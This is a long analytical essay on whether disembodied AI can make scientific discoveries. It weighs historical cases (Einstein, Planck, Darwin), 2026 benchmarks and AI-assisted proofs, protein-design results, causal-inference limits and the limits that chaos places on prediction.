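High-school mechanics is enough to reproduce the elevator argument. No force acts on an object released in the accelerating elevator, so the floor accelerates toward it at the elevator's rate, whatever the object's mass. On Earth every object falls at *g* because its inertial and gravitational masses are equal. If the elevator accelerates at *g*, no one could tell the two situations apart by dropping objects. Someone who had never felt weight could follow this on paper. Einstein had never ridden in such an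 elevator, but he knew what would happen in it because he knew that everything falls at the same rate.

Mechanics shows only that dropped objects behave the same way in both places. Einstein went further and assumed that light and clocks would too, and from this he deduced that gravity bends light and slows clocks. These effects are far too small for anyone on Earth to feel, so a memory of falling gives no reason to believe in them. The principle was powerful because Einstein chose to generalise, and people had always known what falling is like without doing so.

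Einstein's account of his own thinking gives Zahavy better support. Zahavy quotes Einstein's remark, in a letter to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. In the same letter, Einstein described the elements of his thought as visual and, in some cases, muscular. Bodily imagery may well have helped him find the idea. But this is evidence about only one physicist, so it doesn't settle whether another thinker could reach the same idea in a different way.

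Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, rejects the claim that a thinker must have a body at the time of the discovery, but accepts the weaker claim that scientific concepts originally came from people with bodies. Farmer points out that a language model already learns from the records that people with bodies have left. If Zahavy meant only the weaker claim, it would give no reason to change how anyone builds AI.

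Farmer proposes that a good diagram or notation can serve the same purpose as bodily simulation by making a relation easier to see. He is mainly interested in identity abduction, the guess that two separately developed structures are the same thing. In his example, an AI model was shown a figure from research on the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed that the central mathematical structure was equivalent to one cosmologists use to map matter from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. Farmer presents the episode as a demonstration that such an inference is possible, not as evidence of general ability. The model also connected two existing pieces of mathematics, whereas Einstein's equivalence principle made new predictions about nature. But that principle also involves an identity, since it treats inertial and gravitational mass as the same quantity.

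### Theories remote from the senses

A single case can show that bodily imagination is one way to reach a new theory, but not that it is the only way. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck tried to explain the light that hot objects give off. Classical physics implied that they should radiate ever more energy at higher frequencies, and infinite energy in total. Planck obtained a formula that worked by assuming that matter exchanges energy only in units of *E = hν*, where *ν* is the frequency of the light and *h* is a constant. At high frequencies a single unit is so large that the available heat rarely supplies one, which keeps the total energy finite.

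Nobody can feel a unit of energy this small, and Planck did not get the idea by imagining what one would feel like. He called his step an act of desperation, and at first he treated the units as a mathematical device. Balani and Panda conclude that the idea came from a contradiction within classical theory, but new measurements also played a part. Planck found his formula in October 1900, after physicists in Berlin had made new measurements of infrared radiation that contradicted the accepted law. He introduced the energy units two months later to justify the formula. He depended on new data, but other people had collected it and he could have received it in writing. His case therefore counts against the need for bodily experience and in favour of the need for measurement.

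The rest of quantum mechanics also fits Zahavy's account poorly. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up the idea that electrons move in orbits, because nobody could observe the orbits, and built his theory from the frequencies and intensities of the light that atoms emit. A defender of embodiment could answer that Heisenberg still used ideas such as position and momentum, which people first learned by handling objects. Farmer accepts this claim about origins, but a model can learn those ideas from textbooks. Zahavy also cites Kepler's Neoplatonic belief in the central place of the Sun as an intuition that drove a discovery, but that belief was religious and philosophical, and it is hard to see how it came from the body.

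General relativity can also be derived without Einstein's elevator thought experiment. Balani and Panda report an objection by the researcher Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached the same equations from special relativity and quantum field theory, by treating gravity as the effect of a particle called the graviton. But Feynman already knew the equations he was trying to derive, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1915. His derivation shows that the bodily thought experiment is not logically necessary, but it does not show that anyone would have first discovered general relativity this way.

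Balani and Panda argue that a system can invent a new axiom only if keeping a bad one uses up more and more of some physical resource, as persistent errors do in a brain. They think language models lack this constraint, because a model with fixed weights uses no more energy on a false answer than on a true one. They cite tests of three of Meta's open Llama models. As physics questions became harder, a measure of the models' uncertainty barely changed, although the largest model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17%.

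Those results suggest that the models judged their own reliability poorly. They provide little evidence about invention, and Balani and Panda acknowledge that they have not tested whether a physical penalty would produce better hypotheses. Researchers can also give an AI system's errors consequences without changing its energy use, by having it test its proposals and discard the ones that fail.

### Could a reader have found natural selection?

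*Do It Like Darwin*, a forum post that replies to Zahavy among others, argues that somebody could have assembled Darwin's theory of evolution from published work, without new observations. Darwin drew on the geologist Charles Lyell, who argued that slow natural processes had shaped the Earth over immense stretches of time, and on the economist Thomas Malthus's work on population. He also drew on breeders, who had produced dogs as different as chihuahuas and mastiffs by choosing which animals reproduced. Darwin reasoned that natural conditions could determine which animals reproduced instead, and that small changes could add up to new species. A language model trained on millions of papers from every field should be well placed to find such connections.

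In the post's example from current AI, researchers at Stanford had a language model restate a problem in terms of the relations within it, then look for problems with the same structure in other fields. Asked how to predict the way different cells respond to a disturbance, the model compared the cells to consumers who respond differently to an economic policy. It borrowed a method from economics that treats a population as a mixture of hidden groups. Combining it with an existing method reduced one measure of error from 1.65 to 0.13. The post acknowledges that carrying a technique from one field to another is a smaller achievement than Darwin's.

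Commenters objected that Darwin was a poor example because he had spent years on HMS *Beagle* collecting evidence that nobody else had, including the finches of the Galápagos and the distribution of species found nowhere else. When the writer replied that Darwin had not gathered geological evidence himself, they pointed out that he was a geologist. The writer also argued that Darwin had settled on the theory by 1838 without needing to gather anything for it, but the *Beagle* had returned in 1836, so the date doesn't show that he could have done without the voyage. Another objection was that several theories may have fitted the evidence of the 1830s equally well, and that natural selection looks like the obvious one only because it turned out to be right.

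The history of natural selection offers some support to both sides. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, published the core of the idea in 1831, in an appendix to a book on timber for warships. He had not sailed on the *Beagle*, but he knew trees at first hand. Alfred Russel Wallace, who reached the theory independently in the 1850s, was a field collector like Darwin. John Gould, an ornithologist in London who had never seen the Galápagos, recognised from Darwin's specimens that the finches were a group of closely related species.

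So the fieldwork mattered because it produced evidence that other people could use without having been there. This weakens the understanding argument but strengthens the measurement argument. A better test of the post's claim would be to train a model only on texts from before 1838 and see whether it proposed natural selection and preferred it to the alternatives.

### Finding a law or fitting the data

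Historical cases cannot show what current models do, because a model that states the equivalence principle probably learned it from its training text. Balani and Panda cite the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who think that language models appear to perform abduction only because their training text is full of finished explanations. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by testing models on material that could not have been in their training text.

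*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests one part of the jump, whether a model can abandon the answer that comes naturally. The model must complete a partial mathematical structure. In the smallest example, the simplest way to fill the gap is with a single element. But the model may add up to three elements, and it must also find an operation that moves at least one element, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves the links to the known parts unchanged. The only solution is to add three elements, keep one fixed and swap the other two.

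Of 13,300 answers from 14 models, only one returned to the default that had been ruled out. Three of the models solved 159 of the 162 problems in the main set. So models can clearly abandon a default when told that it is wrong. But Shi and colleagues supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, which Einstein had to propose himself, and they say that their test does not cover that part.

AI did worse in a test that gave it less help. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict orbits very well, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it briefly on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet, which should have been enough if it had picked up something like Newton's mechanics from the orbits.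 It predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for an equation that described its predictions, they found a nonsensical law that differed for each portion of the data. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares this to the difference between Kepler, who could predict the planets' movements, and Newton, whose ideas also worked on new problems. The same team found that models trained on the board game Othello could predict which moves were legal but were bad at working out the state of the board.

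Zahavy cites this study as evidence that pattern-finding can miss the underlying structure. It is good evidence for that, but not for the claim that a body would help. Kepler worked out the orbit of Mars without any physical contact with the planet. Newton could connect the orbits to other kinds of data, from pendulums and falling bodies on Earth, which the transformer lacked. The transformer was also a small special-purpose model trained only on positions, so we can't infer much from its failure about a general language model that can ask for more data.

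Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, tested such models in May 2026. They built 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, such as gravity that fades unusually fast with distance, forces that reverse over time, and invisible particles that pull on the visible ones. The model does not know the law. In each round it places test particles, chooses their speeds and charges, and receives noisy records of where they go. At the end it submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts new trajectories. To pass, the prediction error has to be below 10% of the natural spread of the trajectories, and the explanation has to score at least 0.9 out of 1 against a marking scheme written by people. (Another language model does the marking.)

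The researchers ran 11 models five times on each world. Four of them show the range.

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts | Mean explanation score | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5 (open weights) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

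GPT-5.5 predicted best but explained slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.7. Its predictions kept improving with more rounds of experiments, but its explanations hardly improved after the fourth. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the law's numbers, which is close to the failure that Zahavy expects. Claude Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving up to 16 rounds. It also did better when it chose its own experiments than when the researchers placed the particles at random, so choosing experiments was part of its reasoning.

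People designed the benchmark's worlds, and physicists have already studied many of the ingredients, so a model may pass by recognising a familiar idea in a new setting. None of the worlds requires a concept as new as curved spacetime was in 1907. Still, the models recovered a good share of the laws without a body or simulated sensations, using only tables of numbers from experiments they chose. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is large for successive versions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

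The strongest models failed mostly on worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible matter, several kinds of particle or an extra dimension. Wiemann and colleagues trace most failures to too little experimentation. In one case the model measured at too few moments to notice that the force was changing over time. GPT-5.5 more often failed because it never considered the right kind of law, which is a failure of abduction. Bodily experience probably would not fix this. People cannot see or feel dark matter, and astronomers inferred it from the recorded motions of stars and galaxies.

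## What has AI discovered without running physical experiments?

DiscoverPhysics tested models on simulated worlds whose laws its designers already knew. In the second half of 2026, AI systems also answered questions that no one had been able to answer, most of them in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Those fields need no laboratory, so the results test only the understanding argument.

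### Three proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not know whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

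According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. The agents were copies of an unreleased model that could run code and send one another messages. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can blow up. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, for a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other problems, showed them that solution, encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used another program to pass the best ideas between them. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof for Navier–Stokes 88 hours after the start. Another OpenAI model then took 17 hours to produce and check a version in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every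 step.

The agents also built on human ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had produced blowups by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers, but the combination needed an outside force that was not smooth, and the remaining step was to make it smooth. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with heavy use of AI, proved that a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

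The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns the limits of quantum computers. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits and reads the string *T* times. The probability that it answers "yes" is then a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2*T*. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that any such polynomial whose value varies appreciably has at least one influential bit, meaning one that noticeably changes the value, on average, when it flips. If they are right, an ordinary computer could imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly mattered. On most strings it would need more reads than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

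The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a research system on this problem, using an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day and that the proof was verified in Lean. It shows that, for a polynomial of degree *d* with fixed variance, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he has not yet understood the proof, but he trusts it because of the Lean certificate and because four specialists have understood it and written an explanation for other experts.

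The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from the standard estimate. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude improved a long-standing bound on a related question while trying. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a more general form of it. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis the next day.

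### Did the systems form new concepts?

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, though people still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. It doesn't show whether any person or machine understands the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and gave up after more than 250,000 pages. Romero also quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, who objects that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all".

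Alpöge's account is better evidence about understanding than the size of the file. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of it. Alpöge had seen how two ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to a similar situation in the real problem. The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis, about functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function is zero at the same point. Differentiating a function can detect multiplicity, but whole numbers cannot be differentiated in the ordinary way.

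The team needed a substitute and was considering chains of theta lifts, constructions that carry functions from one system of symmetries to another. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for a sum over numbers up to *X*, because each lift would imitate multiplicity. Alpöge says Claude made tens of such suggestions, but he works for Anthropic and took part in the discovery, so he is not neutral. But the episode is close to what de Regt and Dieks mean by understanding, since Claude used an analogy to anticipate what the theory required.

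A clearer example of a new concept comes from OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, published on 6 October among 372 results. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximate answer is hard to compute. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing down an answer so that a few spot checks can catch errors. The new code resembles neither of the two familiar ones she names, and she still thinks that a proof with a more natural code may exist.

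These results are strong evidence against any version of the understanding argument that covers all new concepts. They also make it hard to agree with Roli and colleagues that the insight behind a proof such as Wiles's is not algorithmic. A defender of the argument can still say that the concepts in the training text came from people with bodies, or that people chose which theorems were worth proving. The results also don't contradict Zahavy's claim, which is about physics.

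The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, while a real fluid consists of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so a proof about the equations is not a discovery about water. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026), a mathematician who has worked on the problem, wrote that settling it would not radically change how anyone models the weather or the climate. Modelers in those fields already know from experience how well their simulations work.

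### Hypotheses from existing records

An AI system without a body has to start from what other people have measured to discover something new about nature. DNA databases are a good place to look because laboratories have deposited far more sequences than biologists have studied. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched such databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

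As of October, nobody knew what the system does. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) also reports a dispute over credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

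If Mestre is right about the guidance, the case is weaker evidence of what agents can find by themselves, but it would still be an example of finding an enzyme system in recorded sequences without handling a cell. Learning what the enzymes do will probably require making them and testing their effects on DNA or living bacteria.

Systems that form hypotheses from the literature mostly work in a similar way. They retrieve published findings on a question, and a language model proposes many candidate answers. Other copies of the model then check the candidates for contradictions and for evidence that they are already known or disproved. The system revises and ranks the candidates. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, ranks them in a tournament in which a model compares two at a time. A person usually picks from the top of the list.

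Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that criticism and ranking in this design can only choose among ideas the underlying model has already produced. They cite a study in which the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding system of tools and critics for 1.5%.

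Bisht and colleagues mention one case that was tested in the lab, a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It came from Robin, a system built by the research organisation FutureHouse. Based on the literature, Robin proposed looking for drugs that help the cells behind the retina clear away debris, and suggested some to try. Researchers tested them on cultured cells and gave Robin the results. Robin then suggested ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for glaucoma, and it also made the cells clear more debris. Most drugs that work in cultured cells fail later, but Robin's hypothesis did pass a test that could have shown it to be wrong.

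An AI can also interpret new measurements without touching the sample. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 5 a short request and a laboratory's raw instrument files for one compound. One file came from nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows what each hydrogen atom in a molecule is attached to, and the other came from a purity test. Claude returned its analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

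Claude also flagged four peaks as probably belonging to hydrogen atoms attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and proposed adding heavy water, which makes such peaks shrink or disappear. The laboratory had already done this. Given the results, Claude at first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. This was one routine sample, and a chemist could have done the work, but it shows that the judgement needed to choose a follow-up test does not always depend on having handled the chemicals.

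### Protein binders: Claude designs, a laboratory tests

The same Anthropic post gives the best numbers for a case where an AI makes the proposals and people do the experiments. Claude designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by attaching to a target, so finding a binder is an early step in developing some medicines.

Claude did not write the proteins out from memory. It ran specialised, publicly available models, in roughly this order:

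1. Claude picked the place on the target where the new protein should attach.
2. Structure-design models generated shapes that might fit there.
3. Sequence-design models proposed chains of amino acids that should fold into those shapes.
4. Co-folding models predicted the structure of the new protein together with its target, as a check on whether they would really fit.
5. Claude ran the designs through several rounds of improvement.
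6. It screened out designs that were too similar to known proteins or to one another, or that seemed unlikely to dissolve, to bind, or to be produced by cells.

Anthropic asked for 30 designs per target in each set-up. Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and tested whether they bound.

| Set-up | Time and computing power allowed | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
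| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 48 hours, up to 12,500 processor-hours | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 48 hours, up to 12,500 processor-hours | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, separate sessions for each target | 24 hours and up to 2,500 processor-hours per target | 35.1% |

Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped and the measurements were inconclusive. Anthropic gives 10% to 15% as the typical success rate in the field, but that figure comes from a public collection of earlier designs against different mixes of targets. A fairer comparison is the public competition on one target, RBX1, where 3.7% of the entrants' designs bound, compared with 40% of those from Mythos Preview working on one target at a time.

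The best set-up worked on one target at a time, but it is hard to say how much this helped, because that set-up could also use about three times as much computing power across the 15 targets, and the first two set-ups skipped two of them. The choice of model mattered less than one might expect. Opus 4.8 made several binders for TNFα, an inflammation signal that expert groups have found hard to target, while Mythos Preview, generally the more capable model, made none, and Anthropic does not know why.

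People chose the targets, wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) on how to design proteins, approved requests for network access, and ordered the laboratory tests. They gave no scientific advice during the runs. The test results came back only after the campaign, so Claude could not learn from the designs that failed. About three-quarters failed, which is why the tests were necessary, but a laboratory can easily handle three failures for every success.

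### Are AI scientists built for discovery?

In the same position paper, from May 2026, Bisht and colleagues argue that systems like these are useful partners for human scientists but are not built to make discoveries on their own. They define autonomous discovery as the whole cycle, from picking a problem to communicating the result, without meaningful human involvement. They think the obstacles come from how developers train and deploy the models, so more scale or tools will not be enough. They make an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker returns a verdict or a detailed list of errors within seconds, so the proofs from the autumn don't refute their argument.

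Their first objection concerns the choice of problem. AI systems need a number to optimise and plenty of data, so scientists who use them drift towards problems that have both. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers but the range of topics that science covered shrank by 4.6%. The objection still applies to later results. OpenAI's staff chose the Millennium problems, after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of them, and Anthropic's staff chose the proteins. The bound that Claude improved while failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis is a small exception, since nobody had asked for it. A body would not solve this problem, because somebody would still have to choose the number for a robot to optimise.

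Bisht and colleagues also argue that published papers leave out what goes wrong and what experienced researchers know from practice. They cite a 2016 study in which a program trained on unpublished failed syntheses predicted conditions for making new vanadium compounds better than experienced chemists did. The study also shows that a program without hands can use such knowledge once somebody has recorded it. The binder designs succeeded without it because Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience supplied the laboratory technique. The poor recipes in Material Discovery Bench suggest that designing a new crystal is harder to separate from making it.

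A third objection is that models tend to agree with one another. Developers train them on human ratings, and raters prefer familiar answers. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four companies for scientific hypotheses, the answers converged. The binder results are consistent with that. Most computer-designed binders are bundles of coils, and only 15 of Claude's 354 contained a substantial share of β-strand, which is harder to design, though the specialised models may be responsible for that. The strange code in the Unique Games proof suggests that models can also produce unfamiliar ideas, possibly because a proof checker does not test for familiarity, so the system could keep an idea that human raters would have marked down.

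In 1982 Dan Shechtman discovered quasicrystals when he saw a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. Bisht and colleagues also warn that a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern. They may be right, but many crystallographers also rejected it for years, even though they had bodies and laboratories.

The last objection is the strongest in the natural sciences. Most tests of AI scientists score single answers, and the results of physical experiments are seldom fed back to the model. Anthropic went beyond benchmarks by having Claude's designs tested in a laboratory, but it did not feed the results back. FutureHouse did feed results back, with people running the experiments. Whether robots can run the experiments and return the results without people is a separate question, and nothing about the underlying models rules it out.

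### Cheap checks and dense data

Bisht and colleagues link the difficulty of autonomous discovery to how hard it is to get feedback on errors and how good that feedback is. A proof checker takes seconds. Calculating a crystal's stability takes hours, and the answer is only a proxy for whether the crystal will exist. Making it can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result. AI's successes follow this order fairly closely. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of the same famous conjecture, VP≠VNP, within a day, a much faster pace than that of laboratory science.

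A large archive of past measurements can partly make up for slow experiments. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 contest, many of its predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements. AlphaFold ran no experiments, but it was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists began in 1971 and that held about 170,000 measured structures by 2020. Measuring a single structure could take a laboratory months or years. The contest also relied on laboratory work, because the organisers judged the predictions against structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published.

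AlphaFold also uses records of evolution by comparing a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one needs a matching change in the other. DeepMind's researchers found that accuracy dropped substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences. The models that Claude used to design binders were also trained on measured protein structures, so Claude's success rate depends partly on the same fifty years of laboratory work.

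Plenty of data does not guarantee success. Maltose-binding protein is a common laboratory reagent, but it was the one target for which Claude made no confirmed binder in 90 attempts. Anthropic attributes this to the protein's smooth, water-loving surface, which gives other proteins little to bind to. The kind of data matters too. ElementsClaw learned from far more structures than AlphaFold did, but its data came from calculations, which is probably why it misjudged the vanadium compound.

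## Can reasoning or simulation replace physical measurement?

Better calculations might have kept ElementsClaw from misjudging the vanadium compound, without any new measurement. The measurement argument is that for some questions no amount of calculation or reasoning would be enough. Two branches of mathematics, one dealing with cause and effect and the other with chaos, make this claim exact.

### Identical records, different causes

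Suppose biologists check 100 cells to see whether each of two genes, X and Y, is on. Both are on in 40 cells, both are off in 40, and only one is on in the other 20. X might control Y, with X on in half of the cells and Y matching it 80% of the time. But the counts would be the same if Y controlled X just as reliably, or if half of the cells contained a hormone that X always followed and Y followed 80% of the time.

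The explanations differ only in what happens when the biologists switch a gene on themselves.

| Expected number of cells out of 100 | X controls Y | Y controls X | A hormone controls both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded: both on | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Recorded: only X on | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Recorded: only Y on | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Recorded: both off | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Y on, after forcing X on in every cell | 80 | 50 | 50 |
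| X on, after forcing Y on in every cell | 50 | 80 | 50 |

In the records, Y is on in 80% of the cells where X is on, whichever explanation is right. This probability is written P(Y | X). The probability that Y is on after somebody forces X on is written P(Y | do(X)), and it is 80% only if X controls Y. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes that the two probabilities can differ when the variables share a cause, even with unlimited observational data. Records from a billion cells would make the 80% estimate more precise without showing which explanation is right.

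The same thing happens with quantities that vary smoothly. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) starts from the rule *Y = αX + noise*, where X and the noise are independent and normally distributed. The reverse rule, *X = βY + noise*, fits the data equally well. Suppose *α* is 1 and X and Y both average zero. Setting X to 2 then raises the average of Y to 2 if X is the cause, but leaves it at zero if X is the effect.

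*Causal Structure Learning* (2022) describes finding the direction of causation either by intervening or by assuming something about the form of the relation. For example, a researcher might assume that the effect is some function of the cause plus independent noise. If the relation is curved, this model usually fits the data in only one direction. A disembodied AI can make such assumptions as well as anyone, but if they are wrong, the data may not show it. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) warns that in brain research, a causal model can fit every recording and still be wrong about what happens when a researcher stimulates one region.

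Reasoning about existing records can still provide strong evidence when an experiment would be unethical. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer. Nobody could ethically test this by making people smoke. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues pointed out that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers. To explain that by itself, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody knew of any such gene. Their argument, which required no experiment on people, helped persuade other scientists that smoking causes cancer.

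A disembodied AI can also read the results of the many interventions reported in the scientific literature. It still needs new experiments when nobody has made the relevant intervention and no assumption can safely replace it. Good reasoning reduces how many it needs. *Jointly interventional and observational data* (2013) explains that, in a network of variables with no hidden causes, intervening on a single variable reveals the direction of every link that touches it. An AI that chose which gene to switch off could therefore learn a lot from one experiment, but a person or a machine would have to carry it out.

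### Why better instruments add so little time

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecast starts with an error *δ* and the error grows at a rate *λ*, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time *t* the error is about *δe^(λt)*. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest that anyone can tolerate, *Δ*. Solving for the time gives

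*T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)*

Forecast time grows only logarithmically with measurement precision. Dividing the starting error by ten adds ln(10)/*λ*, or about 2.3/*λ*, to the forecast, however good the instrument already was. If *λ* is 2.3 per second and the tolerated error is a centimetre, a measurement accurate to a millimetre gives one second of useful forecast. Accuracy to a tenth of a millimetre gives two seconds, and accuracy to a thousandth of a millimetre gives four.

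In some systems, physics limits how precisely the starting state can be known, and therefore how far ahead anyone can predict. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses an idealised game in which a ball bounces between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres apart. Each bounce off a curved surface spreads nearby paths, so an error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres, which is enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out starting with much better than atomic precision, so Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball beyond 12 bounces.

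Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, states that if a system has a positive Lyapunov exponent, any agent that runs an algorithm and observes the system with finite precision can predict it only for a finite time. The mathematics is much older than AI, and Ganguly claims no new bound.

### Films of a double pendulum

In *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling* (August 2026), a physician who blogs under the pseudonym chaotropy tried to measure this limit on a real double pendulum. A double pendulum is a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end, and its motion is chaotic when it swings hard. Researchers at IBM had published films of one in 2018, with the position of its joints and tip in each of 378,099 frames.

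Chaotropy used 16 of the 21 runs to prepare two forecasters and the other five to test them. One forecaster used the equations of motion for two rigid arms, with eight numbers fitted to the films. The other was a neural network with about 18,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. Each received the pendulum's measured state at one instant and no further data. A forecast counted as good until the predicted tip was off by a tenth of the total arm length. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the arm lengths as 91 and 70 millimetres, so the tolerance was about 16 millimetres.

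To distinguish errors in the equations from errors in the measurements, chaotropy ran the fitted equations twice. One run began at the measured state and the other at a state shifted by roughly the camera's tracking error, a difference too small to detect on the film. The time before the two runs diverged is how long a forecast could last if the equations were perfect.

| Comparison | Median time at the stated 400 frames per second | At 500 frames per second |
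|---|---|---|
| Neural network against the real pendulum | 0.50 s | 0.40 s |
| Fitted equations against the real pendulum | 0.91 s | 0.73 s |
| Equations against themselves, from two starts the camera cannot separate | 1.40 s | 1.12 s |
| The same, with a camera ten times sharper (estimate) | about 2.5 s | about 2.0 s |
| The same, with a camera a hundred times sharper (estimate) | about 3.5 s | about 2.8 s |

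The last column is included because IBM may have stated the wrong frame rate. *Incorporating Sum Constraints into Multitask Gaussian Processes* (2022) found that at 400 frames per second the pendulum would sometimes gain energy by itself, which is impossible, and that 500 fits much better. Using 500 shortens all the times by a fifth but doesn't change the pattern.

At the stated frame rate, the fitted equations fell about half a second short of the ceiling. Chaotropy attributes this to things the equations leave out, such as friction, bending and air. A better model could recover some of that half second. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* describes a model that combined the equations with a learned correction. On the same recordings, its prediction error was hundreds of times smaller than that of two comparable models. But even a perfect model would still be limited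 by the ceiling. If a tenfold improvement in precision adds about a second, ten more seconds would require a camera ten billion times as precise.

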